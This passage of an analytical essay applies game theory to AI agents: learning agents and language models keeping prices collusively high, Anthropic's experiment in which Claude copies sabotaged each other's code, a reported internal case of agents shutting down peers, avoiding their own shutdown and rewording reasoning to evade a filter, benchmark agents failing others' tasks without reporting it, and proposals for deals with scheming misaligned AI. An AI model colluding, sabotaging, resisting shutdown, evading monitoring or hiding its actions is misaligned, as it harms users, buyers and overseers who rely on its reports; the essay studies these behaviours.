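The agents that learned to cooperate were also evenly matched, since they used the same training method and the same kind of network. When only one side could keep training, it learned to extort the other. A language model in everyday use is in some ways closer to the side that had stopped training, because it adapts during a conversation but its weights usually stay the same. An adversary with access to the model could train another agent against it. Weis and colleagues see their method as a scalable path to cooperation among agents built on large models, but they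 did not test any such models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, in small games, language-model agents learned both to exploit other learners (in the repeated prisoner's dilemma) and to guide them towards cooperation (in the Stag Hunt).

One precaution is to train an agent against opponents that are trying to exploit it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, did this over six rounds, adding a new exploiter to the agent's training opponents each time. Their agent uses only its own experience and payoffs, not its opponent's policy or rewards. It had the best average score in a tournament of five games and also did best when playing copies of itself. The second result is weaker evidence of cooperation between selfish agents, because when the agent played a copy of itself during training, they gave both copies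 credit for their average reward, which directly favours mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates how a move would affect its opponent by putting itself in the opponent's position. The agent learns one policy that counts the opponent's estimated gains as a benefit and another that counts them as a loss. By switching between the two, a single agent got standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The method requires both players to have the same moves and similar incentives, although their payoffs can differ in size.

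Morri and colleagues kept to two players partly because it is then clear who defected and whom to punish. In a larger group, an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone who cooperated. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as workable with more than two agents, a continuous range of actions and incomplete information. Nobody has yet shown that the route Weis and colleagues found, from mutual extortion to cooperation, also works under those conditions.

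## Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Rival sellers can cooperate by keeping prices well above cost, and the threat of a price war deters them from undercutting each other. Pricing is harder for learning agents than the prisoner's dilemma because there may be several sellers, each with many prices to choose from.

### How patient the sellers must be

Suppose n sellers offer exactly the same good at the same cost, and buyers always choose the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the same high price, they share a total profit of Π per period, and each gets Π/n. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes every customer and earns almost the whole of Π. The others then lower their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

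(Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is the condition for grim trigger, with T = Π, R = Π/n and P = 0. The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. It rises because with more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose but can still take all the customers. The threat is credible, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The condition does not depend on Π, so a given δ supports either every price between cost and the monopoly price or none of them. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the firms would charge. Since patient sellers could sustain any price in this range, they still have to settle on one, perhaps without talking. If their products differ, an undercutter wins only some of the customers, so less patience is enough to sustain a high price.

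### A price cut that the researchers forced

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple learning programs set prices for slightly different products. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. For each pair of prices charged in the last period, a program's table held an estimate for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, which made 3,375 estimates (15 × 15 × 15). The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their estimates. They could not communicate, had no prior information about the market and were not instructed to collude.

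Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its own price, was about 1.47, and the monopoly price was about 1.92. Over 1,000 sessions with δ at 0.95, the programs ended up with an average of 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When both settled on the same constant price, it was most often 1.78, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

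A threat of retaliation can keep prices high, but so can a pricing program's failure to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues suspected such a failure in a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms held back output even when they had no memory and took no account of the future. Such firms could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment. High prices that result from poor learning should disappear once a seller adopts a better program, whereas those that rest on retaliation can survive among sellers that optimise well.

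To tell the two apart, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. When the price had been 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the undercutter's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

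After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less than the cut price before recovering. Prices that were just drifting back to their usual level would not have fallen further first. The programs never learned grim trigger, which is permanent retaliation, probably because they were still trying random prices while they learned and it would have trapped them in a price war.

Two other checks support the threat explanation. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish anyone, and they earned little more than competitive profits. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, just below the threshold of about 0.4 for grim trigger in this market, the programs' share of the extra profit fell to 16 per cent. Up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from the gaps between the 15 available prices.

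The share also fell with more sellers, to 64 per cent for three and 56 per cent for four. A δ of 0.95 is far above what three or four sellers need to keep prices high, so impatience cannot explain the drop. With four sellers the table had more than 750,000 entries, and the programs updated each one much less often.

Critics still doubt that such results generally reflect coordination. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites two studies, by den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin, which found that prices can look collusive because the programs explored too little. The forced cut is good evidence against that explanation in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but the programs' threats were not perfectly credible. The programs very rarely played a subgame perfect equilibrium, so in some situations a program would have done better not to punish as it did.

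The programs also learned slowly. At one typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour.

### Language models that worry about price wars

A language model can start setting prices without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

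The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. One told the agent not to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Agents given the first prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether such thoughts affected the prices. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small compared with a monopoly markup of about 0.92, but they show that the written plan influenced the price. Payne and Alloui-Cros could only infer such an influence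 from correlations in their tournaments.

The evidence that the agents carried out their threats is weaker. Under the first prompt, when one agent's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was only about 0.01 lower in the next period. Under the second prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues interpret these responses as reward and punishment.

Punishment this mild would not deter an undercutter. Suppose both agents charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.60 for a single period. Its profit rises from about 34 to 41 in that period. If its rival responds in the measured proportion, the rival's price falls by about 0.03 and then recovers by roughly half in each later period. The undercutter loses only about 3 in total from this response, so the cut is profitable. The agents may react more strongly to open undercutting than to the ordinary price movements behind these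 figures. If they do not, prices stayed high more because the agents feared price wars than because they would have started one.

Another prompt told the agents that early profit was better than late profit, and it hardly changed the average price (1.685, compared with 1.689). This is only weak evidence against the idea that the agents were weighing future losses, because the prompt did not specify how much better early profit was, and a slight preference for it would leave δ far above any threshold.

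In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits were 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

### Sellers that tolerate being undercut

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies the harsher market in which two sellers offer the same good and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs end up pricing close to cost in this market. Language models that set a price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices kept their prices well above cost.

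Other language-model agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing once every 25 periods, and their prices fell towards cost. In separate tests, in a market with differing products, the researchers changed one feature at a time. The two changes that lowered prices the most were hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary, though results varied widely across the five runs of each version.

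This fits the threat explanation, since an agent can't readily punish a price cut it doesn't see. But it also can't copy a price it doesn't see, and copying alone can push prices up. In one run, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. The model matched the program's price from period 3, so the two split the customers and the program kept raising its price. Both reached the highest allowed price in period 21.

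A language model may be slow to retaliate. Against a tougher opponent, a learning program that stayed one or two price steps below it, the model kept its high price for about 200 periods before giving it up. The program took 71 per cent of the combined profit over 300 periods. If an undercutter could take the whole market for 200 periods before a price war began, deterring it would require δ²⁰⁰ ≥ 1/2, or a δ of about 0.997. With two sellers and immediate retaliation, a δ of 0.5 is enough.

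Bichler and colleagues also found high prices without an apparent threat behind them. Two copies of UCB, a standard learning rule that gives extra weight to prices it has rarely tried, stayed near the price ceiling. UCB learns only from its own profits and does not predict a rival's response. Perhaps the two copies tended to try the same prices at the same time, so their profits rarely showed the gain from undercutting.

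### Whether the sellers need to be alike

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same program or model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real sellers will differ in their models, prompts and information, and examines whether prices would stay high despite these differences.

Lee put cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers and ran each mix 20 times for 200 periods. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 per cent with DeepSeek's model. With GPT-5 Nano they captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, so a high price is not always a sign of cooperation.

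Markets that mixed models were not, as a group, significantly less collusive than markets with one model. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. High prices therefore don't require identical models, although every seller in Lee's study had the same prompt. Fish and colleagues found that two GPT-4 agents with different prompts also kept prices above the competitive level.

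In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and the others settled a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, when a rival newly undercut it, Gemini cut its own price only about one time in five. It earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which benefited from the high price it set. Economists call this price leadership, and it doesn't require the leader to punish anyone.

It doesn't explain why the followers didn't undercut by more. If three sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth cuts to 1.50, the fourth raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The followers may have expected a large cut to provoke a stronger response, or they may never have learned that one would be profitable.

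Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

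Promises made in the private channel weren't binding, so an agent could still have undercut the agreed minimum. Price matching can be a threat, because a seller that expects others to match every cut knows it won't keep the extra customers for long. But agents would also match prices if they made the same choice in the same situation, and Anthropic presents the game as an example of such conformity. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. Similar agents don't always avoid conflict, however. Copies of the same model sabotaged one another when Anthropic gave them conflicting instructions for a shared codebase.

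Anthropic does not report what happened when an agent undercut the others, or how likely the agents considered another round. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would help separate the explanations. If a threat was holding prices up, the others should respond quickly, the cut should lose money, and prices should then recover.

A second test would be to change the number of sellers. If they all offer the same good and δ is 0.8, three sellers can sustain a high price by threatening a price war, because this requires a δ of only 0.67. Eight sellers cannot, because they would need a δ of 0.875. Agents that keep prices high out of habit, or because they copy one another, might do so in both markets.

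### What buyers lose

The bargaining range in Fearon's model measures what the two sides save by not fighting. It leaves out the effects on everyone else, and in a market, buyers would benefit from a price war.

In Lee's market, prices rise from 1.33 at the competitive level to 2.05 at the monopoly level, and the share of potential buyers who buy nothing rises from less than 2 per cent to 24 per cent. The four sellers' combined profit rises by about 0.48 per potential buyer, while consumer surplus, which is how much more the goods are worth to buyers than they pay for them, falls by about 0.66. Buyers lose more than sellers gain partly because some buyers go without a product they would have bought at the lower price.

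There is also evidence from real markets in a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Lee cites. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. That suggests the effect depended on how the two programs interacted, though it doesn't show whether either punished price cuts.

Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement. In Anthropic's game, the agents with a private channel made an agreement, while those that matched prices through the public listings reached a similar result without one. A shopkeeper who uses a pricing agent may not intend to collude or know that the agent is doing so. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, it answered no.

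Telling the agents not to collude may not be enough to prevent collusion. Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion between language-model sellers, while an outside enforcement mechanism did.

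## Coding agents with incompatible instructions

Pricing agents can all profit if none of them starts a price war, but coding agents may have instructions that cannot all be carried out. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's models, published an experiment on conflicting instructions in the same report as its pricing game.

The researchers started three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held the Python backend of an application (the part that runs on a server). The researchers told the first copy to rewrite this backend in Rust, the second in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers observed each run for four hours and carried out 120 runs per model.

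All the models soon concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own work, interfered with the others' work and tried to shut one another out. Their methods became more aggressive as the runs went on, and some agents disguised what they were doing.

Nobody had told Anthropic's agents to attack anyone. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes three conditions that together can lead an agent to act against another without being told to: its reward depends on how it does relative to the other agent, it can see that it is losing, and it has a way to turn the other's lead into its own. In one of the paper's settings, 43 of 44 such acts came from agents that a rival was blocking at that moment. Anthropic's agents had no reward for beating each other, but their incompatible instructions had much the same effect. They could see their work disappearing, and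 their administrator rights let them respond.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if an agent settled it by taking away the others' access, and by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs were not settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs, the only exact share that Anthropic gives. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens of runs with each model remained unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

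The 98 per cent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then restored the others' access, and Anthropic counted the result as a truce. Anthropic reports that Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. Greater ability did not always make a model better at coordinating, and could help it use force sooner.

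The figure is also weak evidence of how often agents will fight in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent blog post about the experiment, points out that the researchers chose the incompatible tasks and assigned the administrator rights themselves. The researchers have not released a formal paper or their code.

### How the agents made peace

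The truces began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

An agent whose work keeps disappearing can't tell from this alone whether its rival is a saboteur or a colleague with different instructions, since either would overwrite the agent's work. What the rival builds is better evidence. Suppose the agent thinks the two explanations are equally likely, then finds a working TypeScript version of the backend. If a colleague would build one 90 per cent of the time and a saboteur 10 per cent of the time, the probability that the rival is a colleague rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

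An opponent that only wants to wreck your work, like the purely spiteful agents Clifton worried about, has no reason to accept any deal. But one with a job of its own might accept a deal that gives it a chance to finish, or agree to let somebody else decide.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by comparing how well the application performed in each language and letting the winner take over the codebase. The Rust agent expected Rust to win and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". In its reasoning, it also warned itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded.

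It can make sense for agents to enter a contest that they will probably lose. Suppose the three agents are equally likely to win a fight, but each loses 0.2 times the value of winning whether or not it wins. A fight is then worth 1/3 − 0.2, or about 0.13, of that value to each agent. If the Rust agent has a 60 per cent chance of winning the contest and the others have 20 per cent each, all three do better in the contest than in a fight.

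The loser then has a reason to fight again, as in the lottery over territory that Clifton adapted from Powell. Conceding gets it nothing, while a new fight would still be worth 0.13. An agent that cared only about its own instructions would therefore resume fighting if it still had the means, but the losing agents did not resume fighting.

### Whether fear of retaliation ended the fighting

Deterrence could explain the truces. If each agent expects the others to hit back for the rest of the run, it may gain nothing by continuing to fight, and restraint becomes self-enforcing.

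The reasoning Anthropic quotes gives this reading only limited support. One Mythos Preview agent worried that an endless war would make the system unusable, but it gave this as a reason to lock the others out and end the war. It hesitated because doing so might harm "real colleagues", and it did not mention retaliation. Locking a rival out also makes retaliation harder, much as an attack did in Chupilkin's game. When an agent can win this way, the prospect of a long and damaging fight may tempt it to strike first.

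Deterrence also makes it hard to explain why, in some runs, an agent locked its rivals out and then let them back in, since it had much less to fear from them once they were locked out. Fear could still have played some part, because Anthropic does not say how complete the lockouts were and an agent may have expected a human to object. But the simplest explanation for both the reversals and the losers' concessions is that the agents had stopped seeing one another as enemies.

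That explanation works only if the agents cared about something besides their instructions, because two sides can understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things. Anthropic trains its models to act on broader values as well as to follow instructions, so a Claude agent may hold back once it sees that its rival is working for a user too. The states in Fearon's model have no such concern for one another. On this reading, the truces are weaker evidence about adversaries who care only about winning.

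A third possibility is that some agents behaved well because they suspected a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, which describes the model's safety and abilities, reports that the model is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it may be in a test. When researchers suppressed this awareness in other evaluations, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically, but the turf-war results include no such check.

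The same document describes an unplanned conflict between Mythos 5 agents that were solving maths problems inside Anthropic. A software fault sometimes started several of them in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limited number of requests. Many of them shut down other agents in their workspace and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. This was the only case Anthropic found when monitoring its internal traffic. Anthropic says the experiment was based on behaviour seen in real use. This case may have inspired it, but neither document links the two.

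These agents had much less reason to fight. Each could have solved its problem without stopping the others if they had shared the files and taken turns with the requests. But some did not know what was shutting them down. They blamed a filter they believed was reading their reasoning, and they changed their vocabulary to get past it. Anthropic mentions no truce in this case. Agents that did not know who was retaliating could not be deterred or negotiate with their opponents.

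Three changes to the turf-war experiment would help distinguish the explanations. If the agents fought because they misread each other, telling all three the others' instructions at the start should prevent most of the fighting, even when a lockout is easy. If fear of retaliation sustains truces, making lockouts impossible should lead to more of them, because the victim of an attack could always retaliate. Announcing when the run will end should make those truces break down near the end.

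### What agents remember about each other

Reputation could have played only a small part in these truces. The three agents met in a single run, and Anthropic says that agents in general have "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. Within the run, an apology could still make an agent's next promise more believable. The Rust agent also showed some concern for what the others thought of it, since it worried about appearing to look for a measure that favored it.

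In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents longer to get to know one another. Five agents each had to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation, within 25 minutes in the basic version. They had to share a single machine for running and testing code. They started with 1,000 credits each, bid for time on the machine and could send private messages before voting on the order. A run lasted up to four tasks.

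Agents based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, promised or returned favours in 18 per cent of negotiating rounds, formed coalitions in 27 per cent and appealed to reputation in 6 per cent. When the researchers removed the agents' long-term memory, all three figures fell to zero. That is partly true by definition, because an agent can't return a favour it has forgotten. But memory also affected who got the machine, since agents sometimes gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier bargain. One of them wrote that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

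Concern for reputation varied widely among the eight models. It appeared in 30 per cent of rounds with Claude Opus 5 and in none with the smaller and older models. These percentages are rough because language models sorted the rounds into categories.

Many of the bargains did not last, and agents that had cooperated early on later bid against one another. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to this, because the reports agents wrote after each task encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not finished the job. Unraveling could also produce this pattern if the agents knew which task was their last. The study shows that agents were interested in being known for keeping agreements, but not for carrying out threats, because it leaves open whether they would punish an agent that broke its word.

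### Peace between copies

All three agents in each turf war were copies of the same model, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. When one mistook another for a saboteur, the other two probably did as well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, copies of a model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

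Similarity can also favour peace. Suppose two copies play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and choose the same move with probability m. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do expects 3m from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) from defecting. It does better to cooperate if

3m ≥ 5 − 4m, or m ≥ 5/7.

So if the copies match at least 71 per cent of the time, such an agent cooperates even with no next round or threat. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes, so it defects even against an identical copy.

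Anthropic tests its models on Newcomb-like problems, where these two ways of reasoning can lead to different choices. Mythos 5 is less likely than earlier models to make the choice that follows from causal decision theory. That could make peace between its copies easier, but none of the reasoning that Anthropic quotes from the turf wars mentions the idea. The agents also attacked one another at first, so being alike did not prevent a fight.

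A truce between models from different companies might be harder to reach. One model could recognise the misunderstanding and lower its defences while another was still escalating. Anthropic tested only its own models, though it expects that agents in real use will not all be Claude models. Kumar and colleagues also leave mixed groups to later work. They fear that agents running on the newest models could form coalitions that cheaper agents cannot join.

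*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how other companies' models start such conflicts. It tested 17 models from six families, including GPT, Qwen, DeepSeek and one Claude model. In each of 268 cases, the agent had a task that needed something another running task was already using, such as memory, a file or a meeting room. The agent completed its own task and made the other one fail in 44.5 per cent of runs. A model that reviewed the agents' actions found deliberate interference in 57.1 per cent.

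One Qwen agent, for example, had to book a room for eight people and send invitations. Another team had booked the only suitable room for its regular meeting, so the agent cancelled that meeting. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone made such behaviour less common in the benchmark but did not end it.

Xie and colleagues' results show that Claude is not the only model that will push another task aside. They do not show whether a GPT agent and a Claude agent would reach a truce, because the other task in these cases was not an agent and could not complain, explain itself or retaliate. Tests of single agents also may not predict how a group will behave. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over when the agents interact.

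### What a truce costs the users

If the Go and TypeScript agents had been working for real users, those users would have lost what they had asked for when the agents conceded. *The Agents Called a Truce* concludes that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded.

The users' instructions were incompatible, so any outcome would have disappointed at least two of them. The objection is that the agents decided which two. Xie and colleagues say that an agent without permission to disturb the other task should first look for a way to finish its own without harming the other and, failing that, explain the conflict and let the user decide. A truce meets this standard if the agents stop and call for a human, but not if they settle the conflict with their own contest. Anthropic counts both as truces and does not say how many of the 98 per cent were of each kind.

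Performance may also have been the wrong basis for the decision. A company might prefer TypeScript because its programmers already know it, even if the Rust version runs faster. The agent that proposed the test expected to win it, and the agents that accepted had no authority to give up their users' projects. I think the contest was a poor way to carry out instructions, but it ended the conflict and was better for the users than a long fight, since one of them got a working program and nobody had to repair damage from further sabotage.

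Users can do better when their requests overlap but are not incompatible. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies agents that work for different programmers on the same code and may not know about each other. It counts a run as successful only if the final code meets both programmers' requirements, so a truce in which one side drops its task is a failure.

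*MPAC* (2026) proposes a way for agents to discover such conflicts before they start work. Each agent announces what it intends to change, and a coordinator reports any overlap. In the paper's example, Alice's agent wants to fix a security fault and Bob's wants to tidy up some of the same files. Both agents independently conclude that the security fix should go first, and Bob's agent then makes its changes on top of the fix. The exchange leaves a record that Alice and Bob can check.

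Such a record matters because agents do not always report what they have done. In 31.9 per cent of the cases in Xie and colleagues' benchmark where an agent finished its task to the other's detriment, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor how it had dealt with it. If an agent likewise failed to mention a truce, its user might not learn for some time that it had given up the job.

Agents that keep their promises to one another can cause a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent that gives up its turn to honour a bargain delays its user's work for a commitment the user never approved. Two agents that agree to take turns at the front of the queue resemble firms in a cartel that take turns winning contracts. Agents outside the arrangement, and their users, have to wait longer.

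The blog post proposes giving someone outside the negotiation the power to change goals, stop the work and judge the result. A coordinator with that power could have chosen one language before any of the three agents began. Just giving one agent a title is unlikely to be enough. Anthropic named one agent chief executive in a separate experiment, in which groups of agents built a computer game, and it made little difference to the results.

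## A proposal for peace between humans and misaligned AI through repeated trade

The coding agents in Anthropic's turf wars may have made peace because they cared about more than their own instructions. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not want, might have no such reason to hold back. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein ask how people could live safely with such a system. They propose letting it make contracts, own property and sue. The law already gives these rights to corporations, which also pursue goals of their own.

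The argument is about AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities are roughly human, with wide margins in both directions. People could control a weaker system without offering it anything, and a far stronger one could destroy humanity at almost no risk to itself. A moderately powerful AI might win or lose a fight with humanity.

### Why each side would try to disable the other

In the model, humans attack an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks with such means as cyberattacks, engineered diseases or drones. Each attack aims to disable the other side permanently, because an opponent that survived could regroup and strike back. Either side can instead ignore the other. The payoffs, with the AI's first, are:

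| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack.

The numbers in the table illustrate what would follow if the incentives were this bad, and are not evidence that they are. They assume that a winner can use the loser's resources, that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, and that it is better to strike than to be struck. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be closer to a Stag Hunt or to Chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape.

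Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help. It already expects humans to shut it down if they can, so a court has nothing worse to threaten it with.

### Why protection from harm is not enough

Suppose the law forbids people to delete an AI needlessly or to change its goals without its consent. They may still make it work for them nearly all the time. In this version of the game, humans either exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI either attacks or obeys:

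| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

An exploited AI now prefers obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000), and humans prefer exploiting an obedient AI (3,500) to ignoring it (3,000). The result is an odd kind of peace, because the AI would gain by attacking people if they became kinder and left it alone.

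This peace is also fragile. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but protection can no longer solve it. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than 2,999, when they could get 3,000 by ignoring the AI.

The AI also has little reason to believe that humans will keep their promise to protect it, because whatever it gains from the protection, humans lose. If it expects them to break the promise, both sides return to the situation shown in the first table.

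### How small trades could change the incentives

A contract between humans and an AI not to fight would be worthless, because if the AI broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. But a court could enforce small exchanges, such as giving the AI some computing time in return for help with a vaccine.

Without enforcement, each exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, since either side gains by taking what it was promised and giving nothing back. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Damages for breach of contract change these last two payoffs to 2 each, so both sides keep the bargain. As with the contracts between language-model agents, this depends on a reliable enforcer.

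The right to own property stops others from taking what the AI earns. The right to sue for harm makes it harder for people to get good terms by threatening to destroy the AI. But Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs can copy themselves so easily that they could soon vastly outnumber people.

Courts cannot deter an all-out attack, so the deterrent has to be the prospect of losing future trade. In the model, attacking a peaceful partner gives a payoff of 5,000 and ends the game, while each trade gives 3. After 1,667 trades, a side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking instead.

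That calculation leaves out δ, the weight given to future payoffs. According to a footnote, discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if δ is very high. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 300 when δ is 0.99 and 3,000 when it is 0.999. It is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so at lower values no number of trades is enough.

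How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade once a day, a δ of 0.9994 means that a payoff a year from now counts for about 80 per cent of the same payoff today, which doesn't require especially great patience. If they trade once a month, the payoff a year from now has to count for more than 99 per cent.

Trade also does not remove the danger that a side attacks out of fear, because it only turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Salib and Goldstein argue that trading is also the safer choice, meaning that a side would prefer it even if it thought the other was equally likely to trade or attack. But with their numbers, attacking at those odds brings an average of 3,000, so the whole future of trade has to be worth over 6,000, not just over 5,000 as they suggest.

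They recommend granting the rights early, before any AI is dangerous, so that later systems have less reason to fear an attack. The gesture would mean something because people would be giving up profits they could have taken from an AI too weak to resist.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from relations between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings suggest that trade can reduce hostility, but none of the traders could have removed the other side for good with a single attack, which is the temptation that matters most in the model.

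### Deals with an AI that will soon be obsolete

Some misaligned AIs could not expect thousands of trades, because more capable systems would soon replace them. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes one-off deals with these AIs. Redwood uses "schemer" to mean an AI that strategically works against its developers while hiding its aims. The proposal concerns systems with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future.

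The AI would sell its help against more dangerous successors. It could show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes, or reveal the signals that AIs use to collude. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then spend it on any harmless purpose, such as a favourite cause or computing time to think about its own values.

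An early AI might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. Suppose it values complete control of the future at 100, has a 1 per cent chance of getting it, and would give up that chance by making a deal. If it thinks humans are only 20 per cent likely to keep their promise, it should accept any offer worth more than 5. If it had a 50 per cent chance of taking control, the offer would have to be worth more than 250, which exceeds the value it places on complete control. A small offer could satisfy an AI with modest desires. An AI that always wants more resources would require a much larger offer, though Redwood Research thinks that even this AI might accept if its help greatly reduced the risk from later systems.

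Redwood applies Fearon's causes of war to these negotiations and concludes that the main obstacle is commitment, especially on the human side. The AI has to reveal its secrets first, and by default it will not remember the negotiation. A larger payment can make up for some of the AI's doubts, but an implausibly large one may look like a trick.

Waiting for payment also gives the AI a reason to keep its side of the deal, because the money is worth something to the AI only if humans are still in control when the payment is due. The delay therefore provides some of the incentive to cooperate that repeated trade provides in Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

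Repetition can still help on the human side. Redwood suggests paying at once when an AI can immediately show that a deal has improved its behaviour, so that later AIs can learn that people keep their word. Each AI might make only one deal, but developers would make many, so they would have a reputation to protect, like the chain store that faced one competitor after another. Unlike the chain store, they would want to be known for keeping agreements rather than for fighting.

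### How people cooperated with an AI

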